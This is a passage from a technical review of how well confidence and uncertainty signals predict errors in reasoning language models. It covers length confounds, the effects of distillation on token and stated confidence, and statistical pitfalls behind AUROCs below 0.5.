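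Other evidence suggests that hedging isn't just a proxy for length. Qwen3-8B's hedge count divided by trace length still had an AUROC of 0.611. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length, model and question, and found that wrong responses on H-ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, had 0.435 more hedges per thousand characters than correct ones (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second task, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *SELFDOUBT* uses the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking, which should cancel some of the effect of length because both tend to increase in longer traces.

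Another way to control for length is to compare only traces of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, divided the responses of three recent reasoning models into ten groups by length, calculated an AUROC within each group and averaged the results. They left out truncated responses. These are the average AUROCs over four benchmarks:

| Signal | All responses | Similar lengths |
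|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Average log probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Average negative entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |

Average entropy and log probability lost very little performance, so length explains only a small part of it here. But these comparisons are between different questions, which can differ in difficulty even when their traces are similar in length. In Mallappa's experiment, which controlled for both question and length, the performance of average confidence fell to about chance.

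### Whether the correction removes real information

If traces are longer because the questions are harder, removing the effect of length from a score also removes information about difficulty. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95 percent right, and writes 10,000 on each hard one and gets 50 percent right. A score of 0.95 for every easy question and 0.50 for every hard one is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of each its AUROC is 0.78. But length predicts this score exactly, so regressing the score on length leaves every residual at zero, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

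Uncertainty may also lengthen the trace, because a model that is uncertain about an answer may check it and try another method. Removing the effect of length would then remove some of the uncertainty that the signal is supposed to measure. A low AUROC after residualizing therefore means that the signal adds little information beyond length, but the signal may still be informative on its own.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful part of length. They studied translation, summarization and GSM8K problems, using models without reasoning training. In Llama 3.1 8B, longer outputs looked less certain by total log probability, as expected, but more certain by perplexity and mean entropy. Averaging had reversed the length bias instead of removing it. On GSM8K, longer answers were also less accurate, so the averages tended to make less accurate answers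 look more certain.

For translation, where quality hardly depends on length, Vashurin and colleagues use the ordinary residual. For summarization and mathematics, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length, using graded examples, and subtract that prediction too:

corrected uncertainty = u − û(N) − q̂(N)

Here u is the original uncertainty, N is the output length, û(N) is the uncertainty predicted from length, and q̂(N) is the predicted quality. Outputs therefore get a higher uncertainty if their length usually goes with poor answers. In the example with easy and hard questions, this brings the AUROC back to 0.78.

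The same correction would give an AUROC of 0.78 to a score that assigned every answer the same value, because all the information comes from the second line. A good result after this correction therefore doesn't show that the original signal was useful. To test whether it was, researchers can predict correctness from length alone, then from length and the signal together, and compare the two on held-out questions.

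## What distillation does to the signals

The usual training losses for distillation don't depend on whether an answer is right, so the student's confidence can change without a matching change in accuracy. In one 2026 experiment, a token-level signal was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones in four distilled students. Those students were trained on heavily edited traces, though, and token scores in ordinary distilled models still tend to favor correct answers.

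### What each loss targets

In SFT distillation (supervised fine-tuning), the teacher writes the traces and the student learns to predict each next token. The loss at one position is −ln q(v), where q(v) is the probability the student gives to the token v that the teacher wrote. Averaged over many traces, this becomes

average loss = −Σ p̄(v) ln q(v) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

Here p̄ is the average next-token distribution of the teachers whose traces reach this position, and H(p̄) is its entropy. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p̄(v) ln(p̄(v)/q(v)). It is zero when q matches p̄ and positive otherwise, so the student minimizes its loss by copying p̄.

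A student that copies p̄ perfectly is calibrated to the teacher's wording. When it gives a token a probability of 0.75, the teacher would write that token 75 percent of the time. If the teacher reaches the same wrong answer in 60 percent of its traces, the student will too, and the agreement on that wrong answer across its samples will be 0.6.

Two common choices make the student more confident than its teacher. One is to sample the teacher at a low temperature. A teacher with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 samples its top token 86 percent of the time at T = 0.6, so the student learns 0.86 as its unscaled probability. If developers also run the student at T = 0.6, this rises to 0.97. The other choice is to keep only traces that end in the correct answer. Even if the teacher solves a problem only 40 percent of the time, every trace kept for that problem ends in the correct answer, and a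 student that fits those traces perfectly will give that answer a probability of 1. Some of that confidence may carry over to problems the student can't solve.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the traces and the teacher supplies a next-token distribution at every position. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. With a single teacher, the student again minimizes the loss by copying p, but it now learns what the teacher would write after the student's own text, including any mistakes in it. The teacher may still continue a mistake confidently, as in the earlier example where 55 follows from 54.

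Self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher, but the teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as the correct solution. Different pieces of information make the teacher behave like several different teachers. If teacher z has distribution p_z and weight w_z, the average loss is

Σ w_z KL(q ‖ p_z) = KL(q ‖ g) − ln Z, where g(v) = Π p_z(v)^(w_z) / Z

The product runs over the teachers, and Z makes the probabilities in g add up to one. The student can't change Z, so its best choice is g, the normalized geometric mean of the teachers' distributions. With only two possible tokens, the two kinds of average compare as follows:

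| Teachers' probabilities for the first token | Ordinary average (SFT) | Geometric mean (reverse KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 from four teachers, 0.0001 from a fifth | 0.72 | 0.48 |

In the second row, √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.735 and √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2, and dividing 0.735 by their sum gives 0.79. The geometric mean is sharper than the ordinary average there but flatter in the last row, because one teacher gives the token almost no probability.

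Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the teacher's extra information forces the student to become artificially certain. They prove that a teacher with useful information has lower entropy on average than a model without it, but this doesn't imply that the student's entropy must also fall. In the first row, each teacher has an entropy of 0.33 nats, but the student's target has 0.69.

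Distillation sharpens the student's predictions strongly when the teachers agree. If every training problem comes with one correct solution, a student that recognizes the problem has only one near-certain teacher to copy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also show that when developers choose the information they give the teacher because it helps, the teacher succeeds more often than the student will on its own. A student that copies the teacher's confidence then becomes overconfident.

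### A reversed signal in four distilled students

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, report the clearest case of a signal changing direction. Their measure, TokenProbe, is the share of tokens in a trace whose log probability is above that trace's own average:

TokenProbe = (1/T) Σ 1(ℓₜ > ℓ̄)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, ℓₜ is the log probability of token t, and ℓ̄ is the mean log probability over the trace. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on traces from either Phi-4-Reasoning or Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four students, which were tested on 1,288 mathematics questions.

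| Model | TokenProbe, correct traces | TokenProbe, wrong traces | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0.784 | 0.762 | +0.307 | −0.415 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.790 | 0.774 | +0.254 | −0.367 |
| 4B, Phi traces | 0.810 | 0.891 | −0.404 | +0.858 |
| 4B, Qwen traces | 0.800 | 0.878 | −0.464 | +0.599 |
| 8B, Phi traces | 0.789 | 0.883 | −0.525 | +0.866 |
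| 8B, Qwen traces | 0.782 | 0.852 | −0.422 | +0.492 |

The correlation with correctness changed from positive to negative in all four students, almost entirely because wrong traces scored higher after distillation. Their scores rose from about 0.77 to between 0.85 and 0.89, while those of correct traces stayed between 0.78 and 0.81.

The reason is that the students often got stuck repeating a phrase or a calculation until they reached the 8,192-token limit. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model gives nearly every token in a loop a high probability.

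In a hypothetical trace, 1,000 ordinary tokens with a mean log probability of −0.25 are followed by 7,000 repeated tokens at −0.001. The mean for the whole trace is about −0.03. Every repeated token is above that mean, so TokenProbe is at least 0.875 regardless of the first 1,000 tokens. Longer loops raise it further, which explains why TokenProbe also came to increase with length.

Zeng and colleagues examined 40 traces from each of three student models. The longest run of above-average tokens was 7,096 to 7,811 tokens in wrong traces, depending on the student, and 74 to 545 in correct ones. Log probabilities also varied less in wrong traces, with a standard deviation 60 to 78 percent of that in correct traces.

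Some of these failures began with sound reasoning. One problem was to add up the proper divisors of 284, then add up the proper divisors of the result. The 4B student trained on Qwen traces correctly found that the first sum is 220 and the second is 284. It then repeated these two facts until it ran out of tokens, without ever giving a final answer. On another problem, the same student wrote 6.25 − 0.49 as "6.25 − 0.25" and repeated the error 286 times.

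### Whether distillation caused the reversal

The loops that account for the reversal may not result from ordinary distillation, because Zeng and colleagues had edited the training traces by deleting tokens with low log probabilities. This removed over 90 percent of markers such as "Wait" and "Actually", cutting them from 8.5 to 0.6 per trace in the Phi data and from 33.3 to 3.2 in the Qwen data. The deletions also joined pieces of text that no model had written in sequence. If a teacher wrote step B, then a mistaken step C, then a correction and step D, the student's training trace might contain only B followed by D.

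The Qwen data had other problems. About 71 percent of the traces began with a stock phrase about the question being complex or challenging. Only 82 percent contained a boxed answer, so many of the student model's training examples never reached a final answer.

The students were also much worse at mathematics than the originals. Zeng and colleagues put the losses at 33 to 51 percentage points, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The originals averaged 8,728 and 9,244 tokens per response, so they must have had a higher limit than the students' 8,192. The overall scores were also averaged by benchmark for the originals but by question for the students. Elsewhere in the paper, the originals average about 62 percent across the four benchmarks with an 8,192-token limit. Averaged by benchmark, the students score 20 to 31 percent, a loss of 31 to 42 points. This is still a very large loss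 for a method that normally aims to improve the student.

Truncation affects the signal as well as accuracy. Looping traces have the highest TokenProbe, and those that hit the limit count as wrong, so the traces with the highest TokenProbe are almost guaranteed to be errors. Recalculating the correlation without truncated traces would show whether the signal also reversed among traces that reached an answer.

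TokenProbe isn't a direct measure of confidence, either. It compares each token with the trace's own mean, so it mostly describes how skewed the log probabilities are. Here are three invented traces of ten tokens each:

| Log probabilities | Mean | TokenProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at −0.01, one at −3 | −0.309 | 0.9 |
| Nine at −1, one at −3 | −1.200 | 0.9 |
| Five at −0.01, five at −0.3 | −0.155 | 0.5 |

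The top two traces have the same TokenProbe, although the model is far more confident in one of them, and the trace with the highest average confidence has the lowest TokenProbe. Long loops probably raise the mean log probability too, so that signal may also have reversed. Zeng and colleagues report the correlations only for TokenProbe.

They ran a more careful test on the original Qwen3-4B, comparing responses to the same problem while controlling for length, mean log probability and repeated four-token sequences. TokenProbe's coefficient was still positive, at 0.277 on MATH and 0.148 on OlympiadBench. Repeating this test on the four students would show how much of the reversal remains after controlling for repetition.

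The original models may themselves have been distilled. Zeng and colleagues call them baselines trained by reinforcement learning, but *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists the Qwen3 series among models that used reasoning distillation. If so, the positive correlations also come from distilled models, and the negative ones reflect how Zeng and colleagues trained their student models rather than distillation in general.

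### Token scores in ordinary distilled models

Direct AUROCs from other distilled models also argue against a general reversal. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These are the averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset:

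| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, full response | 0.655 | 0.197 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.622 | 0.296 |
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.268 |
| Agreement with 100 other samples | 0.836 | 0.090 |

The two DeepSeek models account for only four of the 36 combinations. They often failed to format their answers correctly on the question-answering datasets, so Zollo and colleagues used them only for mathematics. Most of the other results come from Qwen3 models, so the averages describe distilled models in general only if Qwen3 counts as distilled.

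Several results in earlier sections also come from students trained on a larger model's traces, including both models in Testoni and Calixto's medical test and the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on GSM8K. Before correction for length, their trace averages had AUROCs of 0.595 to 0.735, so all of these signals tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

None of these comparisons includes the same model before distillation, so they can't show whether distillation weakened the signal. A direct test would be to fine-tune a base model on complete, unedited traces and compare the signal's within-question AUROC before and after. Results for truncated traces should be reported separately, because a change in how often the model finishes could otherwise look like a change in the signal.

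### Answer entropy under a short token limit

Cochran's study of entropy curves included one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The study measured how much sampled answers disagreed at each step, not token probabilities. The "steadily falling" label was almost unusable for this model because only 17 of 1,319 GSM8K traces and three of 500 MATH500 traces had such curves.

The other measures still predicted errors:

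| Signal | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily falling label | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| Number of rises | 0.562 | 0.599 |
| Final-step entropy | 0.812 | 0.786 |

Final-step entropy did better for the distilled model than for any of the three standard models, where its highest AUROC was 0.774. But the distilled model solved only 34.0 percent of GSM8K problems and 23.4 percent of MATH500 problems, far below its normal ability, so the experiment must have caused many of the errors. The improvement may therefore not be due to distillation.

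Cochran attributes the error rate to the 600-token limit on the main trace. In a sample of 50 problems from each dataset, it cut off 58 percent of the MATH500 traces but only 18 percent of the GSM8K traces. If the sample is representative, truncated traces can explain at most 18 of the 66 percentage points of error on GSM8K.

The short continuations could explain more of it. The graded answers came from continuations of at most 150 tokens, and on GSM8K the program took the last number in each. A model that starts checking its work may not finish within 150 tokens, and the last number is then an intermediate result. Five unfinished continuations are likely to end on different numbers, which gives high entropy and a wrong answer. Final-step entropy would then partly reflect whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

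A higher limit for the main trace would help but wouldn't remove the problem. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, 22 percent of the sampled MATH500 traces were still unfinished. The lengths formed two groups, with 22 of the 50 traces under 750 tokens and 11 over 4,000. The long traces also help explain why so few curves fell steadily.

### Stated confidence after self-distillation

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested how the teacher's extra information affects the confidence a model states. They asked models to end each response with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The distillation loss covers these tokens too, and a teacher that can see the solution tends to state a confidence close to 1.

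They tested two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO, on science questions and tasks that require software tools. The table gives mean stated confidence, with the gap between confidence and accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Original | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.897 (+58.7 points) | 0.972 (+48.1) | 0.935 (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 0.971 (+32.4) | 0.996 (+32.0) | 0.973 (+31.1) |
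| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.831 (+49.3) | 0.882 (+43.0) | 0.949 (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 0.911 (+36.7) | 0.981 (+30.5) | 0.985 (+30.5) |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues report eight comparisons in which distillation raised accuracy more than confidence, narrowing the gap between them. With SDFT, for example, Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions rose by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1. ECE and the Brier score also improved in all eight comparisons. They nevertheless conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap, which contradicts their own table.

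A comparison with GRPO, which doesn't use a teacher with extra information, also weakens the claim. SDPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and task. The exception was Olmo on tools, where SDPO's ECE was 0.314 and GRPO's was 0.286. If the teacher's information were the main cause of poor calibration, GRPO should have had the lower ECE more often.

The narrower claim that stated confidence stops responding to accuracy has better support. After SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stated an average confidence close to 1, although the larger ones were more accurate. Qwen3-8B, trained on tool use and then tested on chemistry questions, also stated high confidence, but its accuracy was 36.7 percent and its ECE was 0.599.

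The results for ranking are mixed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer had strictly higher confidence. On tools, SDFT reduced this share from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.351 to 0.503 for Olmo. SDPO increased it in all four cases.

A mean confidence of 0.996 suggests that most answers were tied near 1, so the drop to 0.085 may not mean that the signal reversed. If the correct answer scored higher in 8.5% of pairs and tied in the rest, the AUROC would be 0.085 + 0.915/2 = 0.54. The score would have lost nearly all its information without favoring wrong answers.

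The proposed remedy gives confidence its own training target. It samples several answers from the student, calculates how often the student is right, and replaces the stated confidence in the training data with that success rate. For Qwen3-8B on tools, this cut the gap from +32.0 points to −0.7, and accuracy rose from 67.6 to 70.6 percent. The method teaches the model to state a calibrated number, but the study doesn't test whether the log probabilities of its reasoning or answer tokens become better error signals.

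### Fewer expressions of doubt

Self-distillation can also change the reasoning itself. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. They varied how much of a correct solution the model could see, and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The last column is calculated from the two before it.

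| What the model could see | Average score | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When given the full solution, the model used about a twentieth as many words expressing doubt. Most of that drop came from shorter responses, but the frequency of these words within responses also fell by two thirds. A model that already has the answer has little need to recheck its steps.

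Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses written from the problem alone lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 percent. With responses written while the full solution was in view, accuracy fell to 20.2 percent on the AIME and from 92.2 to 65.5 percent on MATH500. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the difference must come from how the responses reached them, although the responses also differed greatly in length (about 12,000 tokens compared with 2,000).

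SDPO had a similar effect in on-policy training. With the full solution, it lowered the model's 2024 AIME accuracy by about 40 percent in relative terms, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. SDPO also reduced the number of doubt words, while GRPO slightly increased it. The effect on accuracy depends on the subject, since SDPO shortened responses and raised scores in earlier chemistry results.

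Doubt words tend to coincide with high entropy and drops in confidence, so training that removes them can make a trace look more confident even as accuracy falls. A threshold chosen before training may then accept too many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the AUROC of any token score, so the remaining variation in these scores could still rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### Better answers from less reliable reasoning

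SFT distillation can improve a model's answers and their calibration while making its reasoning less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 20,356 traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, two for each of 10,178 medical exam questions. They kept traces that reached the correct answer. For about 4 percent of the traces, they had shown DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct answer and asked it to reason toward that answer.

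| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one response | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, vote over 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| ECE | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Reasoning steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

A language model judged the steps one at a time. Two clinical experts independently checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found that the error rate rose by about 13 percentage points. Even on questions where both versions chose the right option, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent.

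The voting results help to explain how answers could improve without a matching improvement in reasoning. Distillation corrected the majority answer on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159 corrections, the right option was already the second most common answer before distillation. The student learned to choose that option more often, which it could do even if some medical claims in its reasoning were false.

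The distilled model was also less certain of its answer before and during the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues interrupted the traces and read the probabilities of the answer options. Distillation lowered the answer's average probability before any reasoning from 0.75 to 0.64, and its average low point during the reasoning from 0.69 to 0.49. Distillation therefore doesn't always make a model commit to an answer earlier. Unlike the solution-guided model in Kim and colleagues' experiment, this model learned from a separate teacher that had usually worked without seeing the answer.

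A linear probe of the model's activations detected step errors with an AUROC of about 0.82 both before and after distillation, although part of this came from each step's position and surface features. Before distillation, steps with hedging words were about 25 percentage points more likely to contain an error than steps without them. After distillation, the difference was about 23 points.

A reader couldn't detect the overall decline from either signal, because how well a signal ranks steps doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose a threshold on the probe catches 70 percent of wrong steps and flags 20 percent of correct ones, both before and after distillation. The share of unflagged steps with errors would still rise from 14 to 28 percent. A developer would have to check a sample of steps again after distillation to notice the increase.

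The effect also appeared in Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in every model or dataset. The weaker Mistral-7B improved in both accuracy and reasoning, with step errors falling from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, step errors didn't increase. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can imitate an expert's style without having the same knowledge.

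### Questions seen during training

Distilled models also tend to be unusually confident when answering questions from their training data. Zhang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 80 percent of S1, a dataset of reasoning traces, and held back the rest. They gave the model both sets of questions and recorded the probabilities of the first 300 tokens of each response. Far more tokens had a probability close to 1 when the model answered questions it had trained on than when it answered the held-back ones.

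Their detection score measures how far the less certain tokens fall below a high reference probability τ:

score = (1/E) Σ max(0, τ − pᵢ)^α

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, E is the number of tokens with probability below τ, and α controls how much small shortfalls count. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data. On S1, the score separated seen from unseen questions with an AUROC of 0.918. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen questions, it identified 47 percent of the seen ones.

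Overlap between training data and a benchmark can therefore make token confidence look like a better error signal than it is. As with easy and hard questions, a score that only separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones can have a good pooled AUROC if the model does better on the familiar ones. On a benchmark of only new questions, the same score would not help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

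Comparing responses to the same question removes this effect. With only one response per question, researchers can test distilled models on questions written after the training data was collected. Evidence of memorization is strongest in the earliest tokens, so this check matters most for scores based on the opening of a trace.

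## What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. The signal may really be reversed in that model, but a coding mistake, a small sample, or the mix of questions and errors can also push the AUROC below 0.5. Each cause requires a different test, and inverting the score is justified only if the reversal is real.

### What reversing a score does

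If we multiply every score by −1, correctly ranked pairs become wrongly ranked and vice versa, while ties stay ties. An AUROC of A therefore becomes 1 − A. For example, 0.28 becomes 0.72. The least informative value is 0.5, and a score with an AUROC of 0.03 would be almost perfect if we knew in advance to reverse it.

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, found an AUROC of 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1. The study gave 524 questions to each of 20 models, asked them whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it, and combined the two replies into a confidence score with four levels. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1 percent of its answers, and only 25.3 percent of those were correct, compared with 98.6 percent of the answers it withdrew. Its overall accuracy was 85.3 percent, but if a system had shown users only the most confident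 tenth of its answers, 11.3 percent of those would have been correct.

This signal comes from the model's statements about its answers, not from its token probabilities. A reversal this complete could mean that the model misinterpreted "keep" and "withdraw". Its written replies might show whether it did.

### Mistakes in direction, ties and labels

AUROC has the same value whether it measures how well confidence predicts correct answers or how well uncertainty predicts errors. Mistakes happen when code mixes the two definitions, for example by using entropy as the score while treating correct answers as the positive class.

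Althoubi guards against this by declaring the direction of every signal in a single table and automatically testing that the code follows it. A minimal test needs two invented answers. In the correct answer, every token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01. In the wrong answer, every token has a probability of 0.5, as does its only alternative. Any token score with the right orientation should give an AUROC of 1.

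A missing minus sign reverses the results on every benchmark that the code processes, so it can't explain an AUROC below 0.5 on only some of them. Changing the sign of Olmo-3-Think-32B's answer-token entropy would raise its AUROC on MATH500 from 0.389 to 0.611 but lower it on AIME from 0.803 to 0.197.

Giving no credit for ties can also push an AUROC below 0.5. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses a formula that counts only pairs in which the failure has strictly higher uncertainty, so ties count as zero instead of half. If two samples agree on 90 percent of the questions a model gets right and 50 percent of those it gets wrong, agreement has an AUROC of 0.70 with half credit for ties. Without that credit, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which makes a useful signal look slightly reversed. One can detect this problem by calculating the AUROC of the score and of its negative, which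 should add up to 1. In this example, they add up to only 0.5.

Grading mistakes that are unrelated to the score only pull its AUROC toward 0.5. Let u be the share of answers graded correct that are really wrong, and v the share graded wrong that are really correct. An AUROC of A then becomes

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − u − v)(A − 0.5)

With u = 0.05 and v = 0.40, an AUROC of 0.75 falls to 0.64. This matches a simulation by Amit and colleagues, in which label noise shrank the gap between good methods and random ones. The AUROC can't cross 0.5 unless u + v exceeds 1.

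Labeling mistakes that correlate with the score can distort the AUROC more than random ones. For example, a wrong answer key can mark a strong model's confident, correct answers as errors. Reading the most confident "wrong" answers by hand is a quick way to find such cases.

### Chance

When a score has no relation to correctness, its AUROC still varies around 0.5 from sample to sample. For m correct and n wrong answers, all independent and without ties, the standard error is

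SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 25 correct and 25 wrong answers, the standard error of a useless score's AUROC is 0.08, so about 95 percent of useless scores would have an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66. Adding more answers of only one kind doesn't help much. With 25 wrong answers, the standard error stays at about 0.058 even with a million correct ones. When a model is usually right, the number of errors therefore matters more than the size of the benchmark.

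Gemma 3 1B, one of the models Cacioli tested, had an AUROC of 0.483. It got about 316 questions right and 208 wrong, which gives a standard error of at most 0.026. The AUROC is less than one standard error below 0.5, so there is no good evidence of a reversal.

The formula underestimates the standard error when several answers come from the same question, because those answers tend to be similar. In the extreme case, every answer to a question has the same score and the same correctness. If a model then answers ten questions five times each, and always gets the same five questions right and the other five wrong, the fifty answers contain no more information than ten. The standard error is 0.19, not the 0.08 that the formula gives for fifty answers.

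A bootstrap over questions takes this into account:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every response to each question drawn.
3. Calculate the AUROC.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

Althoubi resamples whole questions in this way, as do Zhou and colleagues, who also track each question's original identity. Otherwise, if a question were drawn twice, the program would count pairs across the two copies as comparisons between different questions.

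The AUROC of 0.389 for Olmo-3-Think-32B on MATH500 may not be reliably below 0.5, because Althoubi sampled each problem eight times and the model's 150 or so wrong responses come from far fewer problems. If those responses were independent, the standard error would be 0.024 and the result would be 4.7 standard errors below 0.5. If they contain only as much information as 25 independent errors, the result is about 1.9 standard errors below 0.5, which is borderline.

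The more AUROCs a study reports, the more likely it is that some will be low by chance. When Zhou and colleagues scored only the end of each trace, the lowest within-question AUROC among their 15 combinations of model and dataset was 0.501 for the last 100 tokens, 0.402 for the last 200, 0.509 for the last 1,000 and 0.376 for the last 3,000. The average stayed between 0.61 and 0.64. Such an erratic minimum looks more like noise than a reversal, especially since two of the three datasets have only 30 questions each.

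### Mixing questions

A score can rank every answer correctly within each question and still have a pooled AUROC far below 0.5. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each:

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nine, all scoring 0.6 | One, scoring 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hard | One, scoring 0.95 | Nine, all scoring 0.9 | 1.0 |

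There are 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The score correctly ranks all 18 same-question pairs, and the pair with the correct answer to the hard question and the wrong answer to the easy one. It ranks the other 81 pairs incorrectly, because each has a correct answer to the easy question that scores 0.6 and a wrong answer to the hard question that scores 0.9. The pooled AUROC is therefore 19/100 = 0.19.

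Real traces could behave like this if hard questions require more algebra, since models are more certain about symbols and digits than about words. Reversing the score would raise the pooled AUROC to 0.81 and could help identify hard questions. But a system that used the reversed score to choose among attempts at the same question would pick a wrong answer every time.

Shuffling the correctness labels within each question helps diagnose this problem. It keeps each question's success rate but removes any connection between scores and correctness among answers to the same question. In the example, the pooled AUROC averages 0.10 after shuffling. The actual value, 0.19, is higher, so the score favors correct answers once we account for differences between questions.

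The shuffled value can also be above 0.5. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled labels within each question in their medical reasoning data, the probe for wrong reasoning steps had an AUROC of about 0.60, probably because some questions have many more wrong steps than others. A pooled AUROC of 0.55 on such data would be above 0.5 but below what differences between questions alone can produce.

Pooling answers from different questions can hide a reversal as well as create one. For Gemma 4-26B-A4B, Zhou and colleagues found that negative entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.588, but an AUROC of 0.422 across pairs of answers to the same question.

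Even that figure depends on how one weights the questions. Weighting every pair equally gives 0.422, while averaging the AUROCs of individual questions gives 0.482. With 512 responses, a question that the model gets right half the time contributes 65,536 pairs, and one with only 12 wrong responses contributes 6,000. A few questions with similar numbers of right and wrong responses could therefore account for most of the apparent reversal.

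Mixing different tasks may also explain part of DeepSeek-R1's AUROC of 0.031. Cacioli used six kinds of task but reports this model's AUROC for only two, 0.504 on metacognition and 0.000 on planning ahead. An AUROC can't be calculated where a model makes no errors, so the model may have answered everything correctly on the other four and withdrawn most of those answers. If so, many of the wrongly ranked pairs compare a correct answer on one task with an error on another. The ranking would still be completely reversed on planning ahead, but it is close to chance on metacognition.

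### Mixing kinds of error

When a model makes several kinds of error, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of errors of the first kind, and A₁ is the AUROC for telling those errors from all the correct answers. Suppose half of a model's errors are ordinary mistakes with an AUROC of 0.7. The other half are confident loops, like those that reversed TokenProbe in the students trained by Zeng and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.1. The overall AUROC is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

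Reversing the score gives an overall AUROC of 0.60. The reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.9 for loops but only 0.3 for ordinary mistakes, so it would usually give correct answers a higher error score than these mistakes. It would be better to detect loops separately, by checking for repeated text or a missing final answer, and keep the score's original direction for everything else.

Whether the total AUROC is above or below 0.5 also depends on how common each kind of error is. In this example, it falls below 0.5 once loops make up more than a third of the errors. If a higher token limit or a repetition penalty reduced loops from a half to a fifth of the errors, the total would rise from 0.40 to 0.58, even though the AUROC for each kind of error would be unchanged. A developer who had reversed the score would then have to change it back.

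Different kinds of tokens can cause similar problems when a study evaluates individual tokens instead of whole answers. *Reverse Probing* (2026) compared token scores with expert annotations of clinical summaries. Several of the eight standard uncertainty methods it tested had AUROCs below 0.5. The best of them had a PR-AUC of 0.13 for finding unsupported tokens, compared with 0.07 for random guessing.

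Wording may be one reason for an AUROC below 0.5, since a supported token can look uncertain at the start of a sentence and an unsupported one can look certain in the middle of a medical phrase. Calculating the AUROC separately for the first and later tokens of words, or for medical and ordinary vocabulary, would show whether the low values come from these differences.

### Errors chosen by the signal

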